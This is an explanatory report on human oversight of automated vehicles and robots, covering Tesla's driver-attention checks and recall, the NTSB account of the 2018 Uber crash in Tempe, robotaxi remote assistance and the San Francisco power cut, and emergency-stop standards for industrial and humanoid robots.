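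The simplest check uses a sensor to measure torque on the steering wheel, the slight twist that a resting hand applies. If the sensor detects none for a while, the car shows a reminder, then sounds an alarm. This method is cheap and works in the dark, but it can't detect whether the driver is paying attention. Fortune (2022) reported from NHTSA's documents that in many of the crashes at emergency scenes, drivers had their hands on the wheel as Tesla required and still didn't act. NHTSA's 2024 analysis also found that drivers crashed after meeting Tesla's criteria for engagement.

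A camera facing the driver can track her eyes and head, which gives a much more direct measure of her attention. Liang and colleagues call visual attention a strong predictor of delayed responses, but note that cameras have trouble with poor light and blocked views. A camera also can't show whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it.

Suppose that a driver looks up only when a reminder sounds, every 30 seconds, and then looks down again. If a hazard is visible for 8 seconds and she needs 3 of them to respond, the reminder has to sound in the first 5 seconds, which happens about one time in six. A camera that warns her after 3 seconds of looking away would leave her at least 5 seconds every time, if she looks up at once. Periodic reminders can therefore do little for a driver unless they also change what she does between them.

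The rules for Level 3 are stricter about a blocked camera. If a car under Regulation 157 can monitor fewer than two signs that the driver is available, it must warn the driver and, within 15 seconds, ask her to take over. Rules for ordinary cars may follow. According to EUR-Lex, proposals for UN regulations on warnings for drowsy and distracted drivers were on the agenda for March 2026.

### The recall and whether reminders work

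In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its US cars with Autopilot and sent them a software update. The update included additional checks when drivers turn on automatic steering, use it off the motorway, or approach traffic lights or stop signs. The strictest measure, quoted by Teslarati, is "eventual suspension" from the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly fail to show that they are paying attention.

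Suspending a driver's access to an assisted-driving feature doesn't help in the emergency at hand, but it gives drivers a reason to keep watching the road the rest of the time. It also removes the feature from people who have shown that they supervise it badly, which a reminder can't do.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Tesla's Autopilot recall update was enough, after 20 crashes in updated cars. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that when NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it could find no change in the timing of warnings after the update. That result applies only to a covered camera, and warnings might start sooner with the camera uncovered. Auto Dealer Today's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024) reported that part of the remedy applied only if drivers opted in, and that they could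 reverse it later. Drivers who find reminders annoying are the most likely to decline, and they probably need the reminders most.

By January 2026 the update had reached 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure measures how widely Tesla delivered the software, not whether drivers watch the road more closely. It is unclear whether the inquiry has reached a conclusion.

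None of this evidence comes from a trial of attention reminders. The crash reviews show that Tesla's earlier reminders failed in many cases, but they leave out drivers who avoided a crash because a reminder made them look up and brake. The 20 crashes after the recall also can't show whether reminders work without data on how far the updated cars had driven. A convincing trial would randomly assign drivers to different reminders, let them use the car for months, and then measure where they look and how they respond to an unexpected failure. Counting answered reminders would not be enough, because a driver can learn to nudge the wheel without looking up.

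Tesla could already run part of such a trial by sending different reminder settings to different cars and comparing how often drivers look away for more than a few seconds. It could also publish how many drivers it has suspended and whether they behave differently once they get the feature back.

NHTSA's newer investigation concerns the warnings FSD gives when its cameras' view is poor, for example in glare or fog. The agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. NHTSA (2026) describes crashes in which FSD did not detect that its view had degraded, or did not warn the driver in time to react. In each crash, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency is now examining Tesla's updated detection software and six more recent incidents that may be related.

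Better reminders about takeover requests would not have helped in those crashes, because a car that doesn't detect a failure in its own perception will not issue a request. The driver's only warning is then what she can see through the windscreen, so the car has to keep her watching the road even when its software reports no problem.

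## Safety drivers and remote helpers for robotaxis

A company testing a self-driving car can pay a safety driver to watch the road. Safety drivers are trained and know that the software is unfinished, so they should be more alert than ordinary owners, but they can still look away. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its safety driver had spent most of the last six seconds before the crash looking down.

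Some companies have since removed safety drivers from their robotaxis, and remote staff help when the software can't resolve a situation. These helpers don't have to react within two seconds, but each of them serves dozens of cars, so the arrangement can fail when many cars need help at once.

### Six seconds in Tempe

The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) at night on a road with street lights.

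| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar, classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
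| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and withholds braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

The radar detected the woman early enough for the car to stop. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car slowed from 44 to 39 mph before it hit her, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

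Uber had built in the one-second pause for any situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s². During the pause, the software could verify the hazard, or the driver could take over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When the pause ended, the car would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

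A rough calculation suggests how much these two rules mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, it would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39. The true figure would have been somewhat higher than 17, because brakes take a moment to reach full force. The car would also have arrived almost half a second later, which might have given her time to walk clear.

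The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between the systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But in an independent British test that recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard car of that model also either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

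This driver might have responded to an earlier alarm. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert because the automated system was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later, close to the average for ordinary drivers in experiments. But the software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for an alert to help, so the driver had to see the danger herself. The NTSB estimates that an attentive person would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

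### The driver's part and the company's

The NTSB, which does not assign fault or blame, determined that the "probable cause" was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. A video account in her name was streaming a television show at the time. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash happened a lap later. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such use.

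The investigators listed three failings by Uber as contributing causes: it did not adequately assess safety risks, did not oversee its drivers effectively, and lacked measures to keep them from becoming complacent about the automation. They traced all three to a poor safety culture. They also found that the woman contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona contributed by not overseeing testing sufficiently.

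Uber could have found out that its drivers were not watching the road, because every test car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Over about ten months they identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones, usually after someone reported a possible violation. In autumn 2017 Uber also cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. A second person might have noticed the pedestrian and would have discouraged the driver from watching television.

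The ranking of these causes is debatable. The driver broke a clear rule, and someone watching the road would probably have avoided the crash. But the report also says humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. This driver had completed the route in automated mode 73 times, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. A company that makes one person its main safeguard under those conditions should expect some drivers to stop watching.

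Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and a camera system that chimed and sent a report to the driver's supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause and limited the cars to 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, newer software started to brake more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact.

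### Advice from a distance, and driving from a distance

A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has to handle the last few seconds before a collision by itself. Remote staff deal with slower problems, such as a blocked street or a police officer's hand signals. They either advise the car while it controls its own motion, which is called remote assistance, or drive it themselves, which is called teleoperation.

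In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless lorries, replied that its remote staff can only give information or advice. If nobody answers a lorry's request, the lorry should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Most of the other companies described a similar arrangement, but Tesla's differs significantly.

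| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who requests help | The car | The car or a rider |
| Usual help | Answers to questions, suggested paths | Advice, a changed route, a short nudge forwards or backwards |
| Direct driving | None, apart from a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph | A last resort: starts at 2 mph or less, with a limit of 10 mph |
| The car's own check | Can reject or delay advice | Must grant access to the controls |
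| Median one-way delay | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Not stated |

Waymo's letter says that its agents don't watch any particular car. A request goes to a free agent with the right certification, who looks at the scene, gives an answer and returns to the pool. The car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime, and in the "vast majority" of cases it resolves the question before the agent answers. The agents' tasks range from checking whether a car is empty to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A separate US team handles collisions, police and towing. Only that team may use the 2 mph tool, which Waymo said in February it had never used outside training.

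Tesla's remote operators can drive a car directly as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or Tesla employee. The operator may take control only when the car is stopped, and the software first checks the connection and the car's condition.

Delay matters much more for this kind of help. At 10 mph a car covers 4.5 metres a second. If Tesla's connection took 150 milliseconds each way, like Waymo's in the US, the car would move 0.7 metres before the picture reached the operator and another 0.7 before her command reached the car, not counting her reaction time. That delay is tolerable for clearing a junction at a crawl but would be dangerous in moving traffic. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research finding that even a 300-millisecond delay could make remote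 driving dangerous. Tesla's low speed limit therefore makes sense, but without the company's latency figures, outsiders can't tell how much margin it leaves.

The same report collected latency figures from other companies. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds one way and 500 at worst, while Motional reported 300 from car to staff and 80 from staff to car. Markey's office argues that such differences expose serious risks, but that seems overstated when staff only advise the car. An agent needs seconds to look at a scene and answer, so an extra tenth of a second in transmission changes little, provided the car checks the advice against its surroundings before acting.

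### When the advice is wrong

Every company assured the senator that its cars would disregard dangerous advice. Waymo cited a video in its letter in which a remote agent suggests a path and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it.

A Waymo showed the limits of that check when it illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. According to Senator Markey's office, NTSB found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent. Markey's report raises two questions without answering them: whether the agent had a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture.

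The car's check on the remote agent works better against bad paths than against wrong answers to factual questions. The car can detect a cyclist without help, so it can easily reject a path that leads into one. But it often asks for help because its own sensors and software can't settle a question, such as whether a sign applies. If the agent gets that wrong, the car may have no better information to check the answer against.

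This is a kind of reverse automation bias, in which the software accepts a person's answer too readily. Waymo could reduce the risk by requiring a second agent to agree before the car goes ahead on some answers, such as "the bus is not loading", though this would take more staff time.

### What the companies withheld

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo argued in its letter that competitors could learn too much from the figure, and that a raw count would be a poor measure of driving quality because the car resolves most requests on its own. The second argument is reasonable, but it also supports publishing the number of requests that did need an answer.

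Waymo also withheld information about incidents that remote assistance contributed to and about its internal rules, including the ratio of agents to cars. Tesla did not answer questions on these topics or on latency, citing trade secrets. Motional said that remote assistance had not contributed to any crash or near-miss. It also reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 6% of its remote interactions, down from about 90% in 2022, but it gave no total, so these percentages don't show how much help its cars need now.

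A footnote in the original letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an anonymous former Waymo operator, who reportedly said in 2021 that he had intervened about 30 times a day. Waymo, by contrast, had reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles for all of 2020. The two figures may count different things, since an agent can help a car without switching off its automated system. The operator's account is also only one person's and five years old, so it can't establish today's rate.

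Waymo (2026) stated publicly that it has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for about 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines.

### How many helpers a fleet needs

Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often cars ask and how long each request takes. Because the companies publish neither, the rates in this example are invented. Suppose that all 3,000 cars are on the road, that each asks for help once an hour, and that a request takes an agent 30 seconds. The average number of busy agents is then

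3,000 × 1 × 30 / 3,600 = 25

With 70 agents on duty, hardly any car would have to wait. If cars request help independently of one another, the number of busy agents averages about 25, with a standard deviation of about 5, so all 70 would almost never be busy at once.

The danger is an event that makes many cars request help at the same time. If every car makes six requests an hour, the fleet sends 18,000 requests an hour and needs 150 agents. Seventy agents can answer only 8,400 an hour, so the backlog initially grows by 9,600 an hour, or 160 a minute.

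The backlog doesn't grow at that rate for long if waiting cars send no further requests. It levels off once the cars still moving send only as many requests as the agents can handle, which happens at 8,400 / 6 = 1,400 cars. The rest, just over half the fleet, are then stationary. On average, a car drives for 10 minutes, then waits about 11 minutes for an agent to spend half a minute on its request.

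A local event would affect only some of the cars. If 1,000 of them asked for help six times as often as usual and the rest asked at the usual rate, the work would occupy about 67 agents, just within capacity. But a jammed junction takes longer to assess than an open road. If each request from those 1,000 cars took 45 seconds instead of 30, the company would need about 92 agents and the queue would grow. Waymo also certifies agents for particular tasks, so not every agent can take every request.

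### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars had instructions to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may still "occasionally" ask an agent for confirmation before it crosses. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars sent so many requests in a short period that a backlog built up, and the slow answers added to congestion on already jammed streets.

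Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city hearing on the outage was told of almost 1,600 stoppages, and that many cars stalled at junctions or blocked emergency services. The two figures work out to about one stoppage for every four or five signals crossed. Some cars may have stopped for other reasons, such as traffic, but these figures suggest that getting stuck was not rare.

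Waiting for confirmation may be right for a single robotaxi at a quiet junction, but not for one in the path of a fire engine. Stopping can keep a robotaxi's own passengers safe while endangering people elsewhere, and the danger grows with each additional car that stops.

One San Francisco emergency dispatcher also spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The city's emergency director told a hearing that dispatchers had called the hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood said that stalled cars had severely impaired the fire department's response, according to Piedmont Exedra's *SF supe calls for hearing on Waymo's stalled cars 'making matters worse'* (2025). None of these reports states how long any fire engine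 was delayed.

Waymo apologised at the hearing in March 2026 and said the surge in requests had also caused the hotline delays, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. The hotline probably needs staff who don't handle requests from cars, because a fire crew that needs a car moved should not have to wait behind those requests. The city and Waymo also agreed that first responders had been removing too many disabled cars.

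Helping cars one at a time may not clear a jam, even when agents are free. A post at Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. An agent who takes the next request in the queue and sees only one car's surroundings can't easily work out which cars those are.

During the outage, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards, it began sending all its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively". It also promised better emergency plans and updated training for first responders.

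These changes mainly reduce the number of requests, which is more effective than hiring more agents. In the invented example, halving the surge from six requests an hour to three cuts the number of agents needed from 150 to 75. But each confirmation Waymo removes also removes a check, and how much safety is lost depends on how often agents said "no". If they approved nearly every crossing, the confirmations mostly added delay. Waymo has the records to calculate how often agents said "no" but does not give the figure in its account.

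Zoox, another robotaxi company, said in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of available robotaxis, call in more staff or transfer sessions to another centre. Taking cars off the road limits how many can get stuck, but it has to happen before the streets jam because cars already in gridlock can't leave.

### The fourth of July and riders who do not answer

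Waymo cars were stranded in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, and Mahmood has sent an inquiry about what KQED calls that day's "traffic breakdown". The cause matters for judging the December changes. Information about power cuts would not help with streets full of people leaving a fireworks display, or with an overloaded mobile network. If the cars stopped because they were again waiting for answers from remote helpers, Waymo had fixed one cause of the requests but not the delays in answering them.

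Remote staff also depend on the people inside the car. Reports in 2026 described riders who fell asleep in robotaxis and did not answer remote staff. A human taxi driver can see whether a passenger is breathing normally and shake her by the shoulder, but a remote employee can only talk to her and, in some cars, cannot see her. Tesla's operators have two-way audio with riders, whereas Motional's remote agents can see outside the car but have no access to cabin cameras or sound.

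A rider's silence is ambiguous, like that of a watch wearer who doesn't cancel an emergency call. The rider may be asleep, drunk or seriously ill. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week. At an invented rate of one unresponsive rider per 10,000 rides, that would be about 40 a week, of whom perhaps one would need a doctor. Waiting each time would eventually leave someone without help, but calling an ambulance each time would send about 39 crews a week on needless trips, in cities that already complain about doing the companies' work.

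A better sequence would start with a louder voice and cabin lights, then send a company employee to the car. If a camera showed signs of illness, the company would send an ambulance at once. Motional already sends field staff to cars that it can't help remotely. For a sleeping rider, this works only if an employee is near enough to arrive within minutes.

### The safety record and the rules

The companies' main defence is that their cars crash less. Waymo says in its letter that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The comparison is Waymo's own, but it answers part of the criticism because those miles include any help the agents gave. If the figure is right, the cars and agents together were much safer than ordinary drivers, however often the cars asked for help.

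Markey's office replies that frequent remote help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and that the public can't judge the risk while the companies hide how often it happens. It also objects that half of Waymo's agents need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo says it trains these agents in local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks for its US team.

The rate of requests for help seems to matter less as a measure of autonomy than as a measure of how the service copes when remote agents can't keep up. A crash record drawn mostly from ordinary days is weak evidence of that, and it leaves out harm that robotaxis cause without a collision, such as delaying an ambulance. Both sides can therefore be right, because the cars may be very safe in traffic while the service remains fragile in an emergency.

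In their letters, the companies cite few binding rules for remote staff. Zoox cites a section of California's vehicle regulations that sets training requirements, and Nuro says that the state reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. Zoox also has a federal exemption for its vehicles that allows remote guidance and requires training and reporting. The companies otherwise refer to a best-practice document that an industry consortium published in 2023. In 2025, an outside auditor examined training and daily operations at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that the company followed the document.

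No federal standards govern remote assistance, according to Senator Markey's office. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate, and his office says he is working on a law with "strict guardrails" for remote operators. San Francisco's mayor has written to the state asking for tighter rules, KQED reports.

Markey's report gives most attention to limits on latency and a requirement for US licences. These would have made little difference in December, when cars waited because too few agents were free. A rule aimed at that failure would set a maximum waiting time for cars that block a lane and for calls from first responders. It would also require companies to show in a drill that they can meet that limit when all the cars in a district request help at once.

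## Stop buttons and human correction for robots

Stopping has been a main safeguard for industrial robots for decades because a stopped factory robot usually only delays production. It works less well for robotaxis, which can block an ambulance when they stop, and for robots that fall over or drop out of the sky without power. Robots have also begun to learn from the people who interrupt them, so an override can help train a robot as well as prevent harm.

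### Emergency stops and protective stops

An emergency stop is the red button a person presses on seeing danger. A protective stop starts when a sensor detects a hazard, for example when somebody opens a gate, breaks a light beam or walks into a scanner's field. Someone has to release the button and deliberately restart the robot after an emergency stop, but some robots may resume by themselves after a protective stop once the area is clear.

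The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines sorts stops into three categories:

| Category | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once and mechanical brakes engage | The arm may leave its path or jolt its load |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine under control, then lose power | The motor control has to work until the machine is still |
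| 2 | The motors brake the machine and keep their power | The machine could start moving again after a fault |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits a protective stop when someone walks past and leaves, as long as a separate function checks that the arm stays still and cuts the power if it moves.

In February 2025, ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, the first since 2011. Part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has separate clauses for the emergency stop, the protective stop and a "normal stop" for routine interruptions. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, a normal stop should not accidentally release the load, and it is meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. If workers press the emergency stop whenever a part jams, their colleagues learn that a press rarely means danger.

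Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. It covers limits on stopping time and stopping distance, and a mandatory annex explains how to measure both. The standard also includes most of an earlier specification for robots that work alongside people. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application, and an arm that is safe by itself becomes dangerous when it holds a knife.

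Another clause covers the enabling function, which works in the opposite way to a stop button. A person programming a robot at close range typically holds a switch half-pressed on a handheld panel, and the robot can move only while she does so. If she lets go or clenches her hand in fright, the robot stops.

### Why the stop circuit is separate

Designers keep the emergency stop independent of the robot's main software because that software may have failed. In the traditional circuit, current flows through closed contacts in the button to relays that supply the motors. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart, the relays open and the motors lose power. A cut cable also opens the relays, so this common fault stops the robot instead of disabling the button. The circuit usually has two such channels, so one stuck contact cannot disable the button.

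Newer robots often send the stop signal through a safety controller with its own software. That software is small, engineers test it separately, and it takes no instructions from the program that plans the robot's movements. The principle dates back to at least 1989, when *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) quoted a draft American standard that called for an emergency stop "using hardware based components".

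*Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* describes an experiment in which the robot instead had to learn to obey the stop button. An arm moved towards an egg at constant speed, and a person pressed the button to stop it as close to the egg as possible. In the first ten attempts of each trial, a hard-wired rule stopped the arm. In the other 40, programs that had learned to stop by trial and error took over. Each condition included a delay of 50 milliseconds to imitate a heavier computing load. An arm moving at 1 metre per second covers 5 centimetres in that time, enough to crush the egg. The design suits a study of learning, but on a real machine the stop would be only as reliable as the training, as it is when a user types "stop" into a phone agent's chat.

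### How far away a person has to be

A protective stop works only if the robot comes to rest before the person reaches it. Engineers calculate the distance at which the stop has to begin:

S = v_h × (T_d + T_s) + v_r × T_d + B + margins

Here v_h is the person's speed, T_d is the time to detect her and send the stop signal, T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop, v_r is the robot's speed towards her before it brakes, and B is the distance it covers while braking. The margins allow for an arm stretched out ahead of the body and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

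Suppose a person approaches a robot at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to detect her and 0.4 seconds to stop. In those 0.5 seconds she covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres. The robot moves towards her at 1.0 metre per second for the first 0.1 seconds, which adds 0.1 metres, and travels another 0.2 metres while it brakes. Together they cover 1.1 metres, before margins.

If a human has to notice the danger and press a button, T_d becomes that person's reaction time. Each extra second adds 2.6 metres, because both the person and the robot keep moving:

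| Who or what starts the stop | Time before braking | Distance before margins |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.1 s | 1.1 m |
| Alert person, average time in a 1984 experiment | 0.53 s | 2.2 m |
| Slow response in the same experiment | 1.42 s | 4.5 m |
| Person who first has to look up (invented) | 3 s | 8.6 m |

Few workshops can keep 4.5 metres clear around every robot, let alone 8.6. The human rows also apply only if somebody is watching, whereas a sensor takes about the same time whenever someone approaches. Sensors therefore stop the robot when people come near, and the red button is a backup for hazards they miss. The new standard also covers a third method, which limits the robot's power and force so that contact does not injure anyone. This can remove the need for a gap, but the robot generally has to be slow and light.

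### How fast people press the button

Only a few experiments have timed people stopping a robot that was going wrong, and those described here date from the 1980s. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) summarises Japanese research from 1984 in which participants pressed a button to make a robot rise, but it moved towards them instead. They hit the stop after 0.53 seconds on average, and the mean plus two standard deviations was 1.42 seconds.

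A robot moving at 14 centimetres per second, the speed the Japanese researchers favoured, travels about 20 centimetres in 1.42 seconds. That distance is roughly the closest a programmer's face comes to the arm. At 25 centimetres per second, the limit that American and international standards set at the time, the robot travels 36 centimetres. Helander and colleagues called the higher limit "clearly arbitrary". Some people would respond too late even at the lower speed, since about 4% of responses would take longer than 1.42 seconds if the times followed a lognormal curve with that mean and spread.

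In a pilot experiment, nine men watched a robot arm move back and forth 20 to 30 times per trial and hit a large button if it overshot its target. The arm overshot three times.

| Arm speed | Average reaction time | Distance past the target |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | 0.40 s | 6 cm |
| 45 cm/s | 0.25 s | 10.9 cm |

Tripling the arm's speed less than doubled the overshoot, because the men noticed a fast overshoot sooner. This doesn't mean fast robots are safe, because the men had practised, had nothing else to do and knew that the arm would soon overshoot.

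Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot motion*, tested five students and four industrial workers under less favourable conditions. The robot moved further before they responded if they had a demanding second task, the light was dim or the motion began at the edge of their vision. Beauchamp recommended that robots without a dead-man's switch move no faster than 17 centimetres per second when people are near.

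A better button would save very little of this time. Collins had 12 men stop a misbehaving robot from a handheld panel and timed only their hand movement, starting after they had noticed the fault. The average was 0.11 seconds for a large button on the front and 0.17 seconds for a small one on the side. A robot moving at 25 centimetres per second travels 1.5 centimetres in the extra 0.06 seconds. People in the Japanese experiment must have spent most of the 0.53 seconds noticing and deciding.

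The decision also depends on what a stop costs. Helander and colleagues use signal detection theory, which describes how people separate a real signal from noise. In simplified form, it is worth pressing when the movement she sees is at least this many times as likely to come from a dangerous robot as from a safe one:

(safe movements / dangerous movements) × (cost of a needless stop / cost of a missed danger)

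In an invented example, one odd-looking movement in 1,000 is dangerous, and missing it is 100 times as bad as a needless stop. The threshold for pressing stop is then 999 × 1/100, or about 10, meaning that what the worker sees must be about 10 times as likely with a dangerous movement as with a harmless one. If a manager complains about every interruption, and a needless stop comes to feel ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 100 and the worker waits for much clearer evidence. Helander and colleagues warn that pressure to keep a production line moving can have this effect. Making a robot easy to restart should therefore help workers press stop in time.

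None of these experiments involved an owner at home who had no reason to expect a fault, so her response would probably be slower.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

An industrial arm is usually safe without power because its brakes hold it in place, but a humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If its legs go limp when its hips are 0.9 metres above the floor, the hips hit the floor at about 4 metres per second, ignoring friction. The fall takes 0.43 seconds, so somebody standing next to the robot would barely have started to move.

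A safer stop for a walking robot resembles a category 1 stop. The robot stops walking, lowers itself into a crouch or onto its knees, and then cuts the power. This takes longer, which increases the separation distance. If lowering takes 2 seconds and the robot drifts 0.5 metres meanwhile, the distance rises from the 1.1 metres above to about 4.0 metres, plus the robot's height in case it topples.

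Controlled lowering also depends on the balance software, the motors and the battery, any of which may have failed. A separate circuit can still cut the power if the robot does not lower itself in time, but the robot then falls. A stop button cannot make that fall safe for someone close enough to be hit, so makers also have to keep people away from a walking robot or build one too light to hurt them badly. A robot on a broad wheeled base is much less likely to fall when its power is cut.

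Cutting the power is even less suitable for a drone. From a height of 50 metres, it would hit the ground after about 3 seconds at more than 100 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Hovering is the closest it can come to stopping, which gives the pilot time to think but drains the battery. Many consumer drones, including those from the Chinese maker DJI, let the owner choose in advance whether the drone will hover, land, or return to its takeoff point if the radio link drops.

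Each choice suits a different place. Flying back is sensible over open fields, and the drone usually climbs to a preset height first to clear obstacles. Under a bridge, that climb causes a crash. Landing at once is a bad idea over a lake, and hovering only postpones the decision until the battery runs low. The pilot therefore has to choose before take-off, when she can see the surroundings. Some drones also have a command that stops the motors in mid-air, which requires a deliberate movement of the control sticks to prevent accidental use.

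### The unfinished standard for humanoids

The engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stay upright without power. When ISO proposed a new standard, it identified gaps in the existing ones. ISO's rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply in industry.

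The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), was still a committee-stage draft in June 2026, with a consultation under way. It covers robots on legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". A separate second part will cover installing such robots safely in a workplace. Novanta, a component maker in the working group, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around the middle of 2028.

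The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover humanoids in homes. It also leaves out flying robots and robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 likewise excludes consumer products and airborne robots. Companies selling home humanoids can follow the older service-robot standard, but even the industrial rules for this kind of machine are not ready.

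### Remote operators at home and on the pavement

When 1X opened orders for its humanoid home robot, NEO, in October 2025, it said that owners could schedule a session with one of its staff for chores the robot could not yet do. The operator sees through the robot's cameras and moves its arms using a virtual-reality headset and controllers. According to 1X, the owner has to approve the session, and can blur people in the picture and mark areas as off limits. The takeover is therefore planned, unlike a robotaxi's request for help, and is also used to record how to do the chore.

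Delivery robots need help at shorter notice. In 2019 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that staff in Colombia guided Kiwi's small food-delivery robots around Berkeley, California. They watched each robot's surroundings on camera and sent it a new point to head for every 5 to 10 seconds. The robot steered itself there, so network delay mattered less than it would with a joystick. Each person could handle up to three robots, and with three they sent an instruction every 2 or 3 seconds on average.

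If the link drops, a robot that an operator guides from point to point runs out of instructions within seconds and can stop. Stopping is a good fallback on a wide pavement, but a robot halfway across a road should finish crossing by itself. The operator can help by never setting a point in the middle of a crossing.

NEO's case is harder, and public accounts of it cover privacy more than lost connections. A safe design would have to keep the robot balanced without any signal from the operator. It should also finish or undo whatever the operator had started. If the robot is holding a full glass over a sofa, for example, freezing isn't safe and opening the hand is worse. The owner may be at work during a session, unable to reach a stop button on the robot, so she needs one in the app. The robot also needs a fallback in case the app's stop signal doesn't arrive.

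### When people step in

Robots that fetch and tidy often fail slowly, by getting stuck or doing the wrong thing step by step. *Signal or 'Noise' (2026)* describes how people responded to robot errors outside the laboratory. They reacted to 97.67% of the errors, after 18.81 seconds on average. The standard deviation was 36.56 seconds, nearly twice the mean, which suggests that a few reactions came very late and most came sooner.

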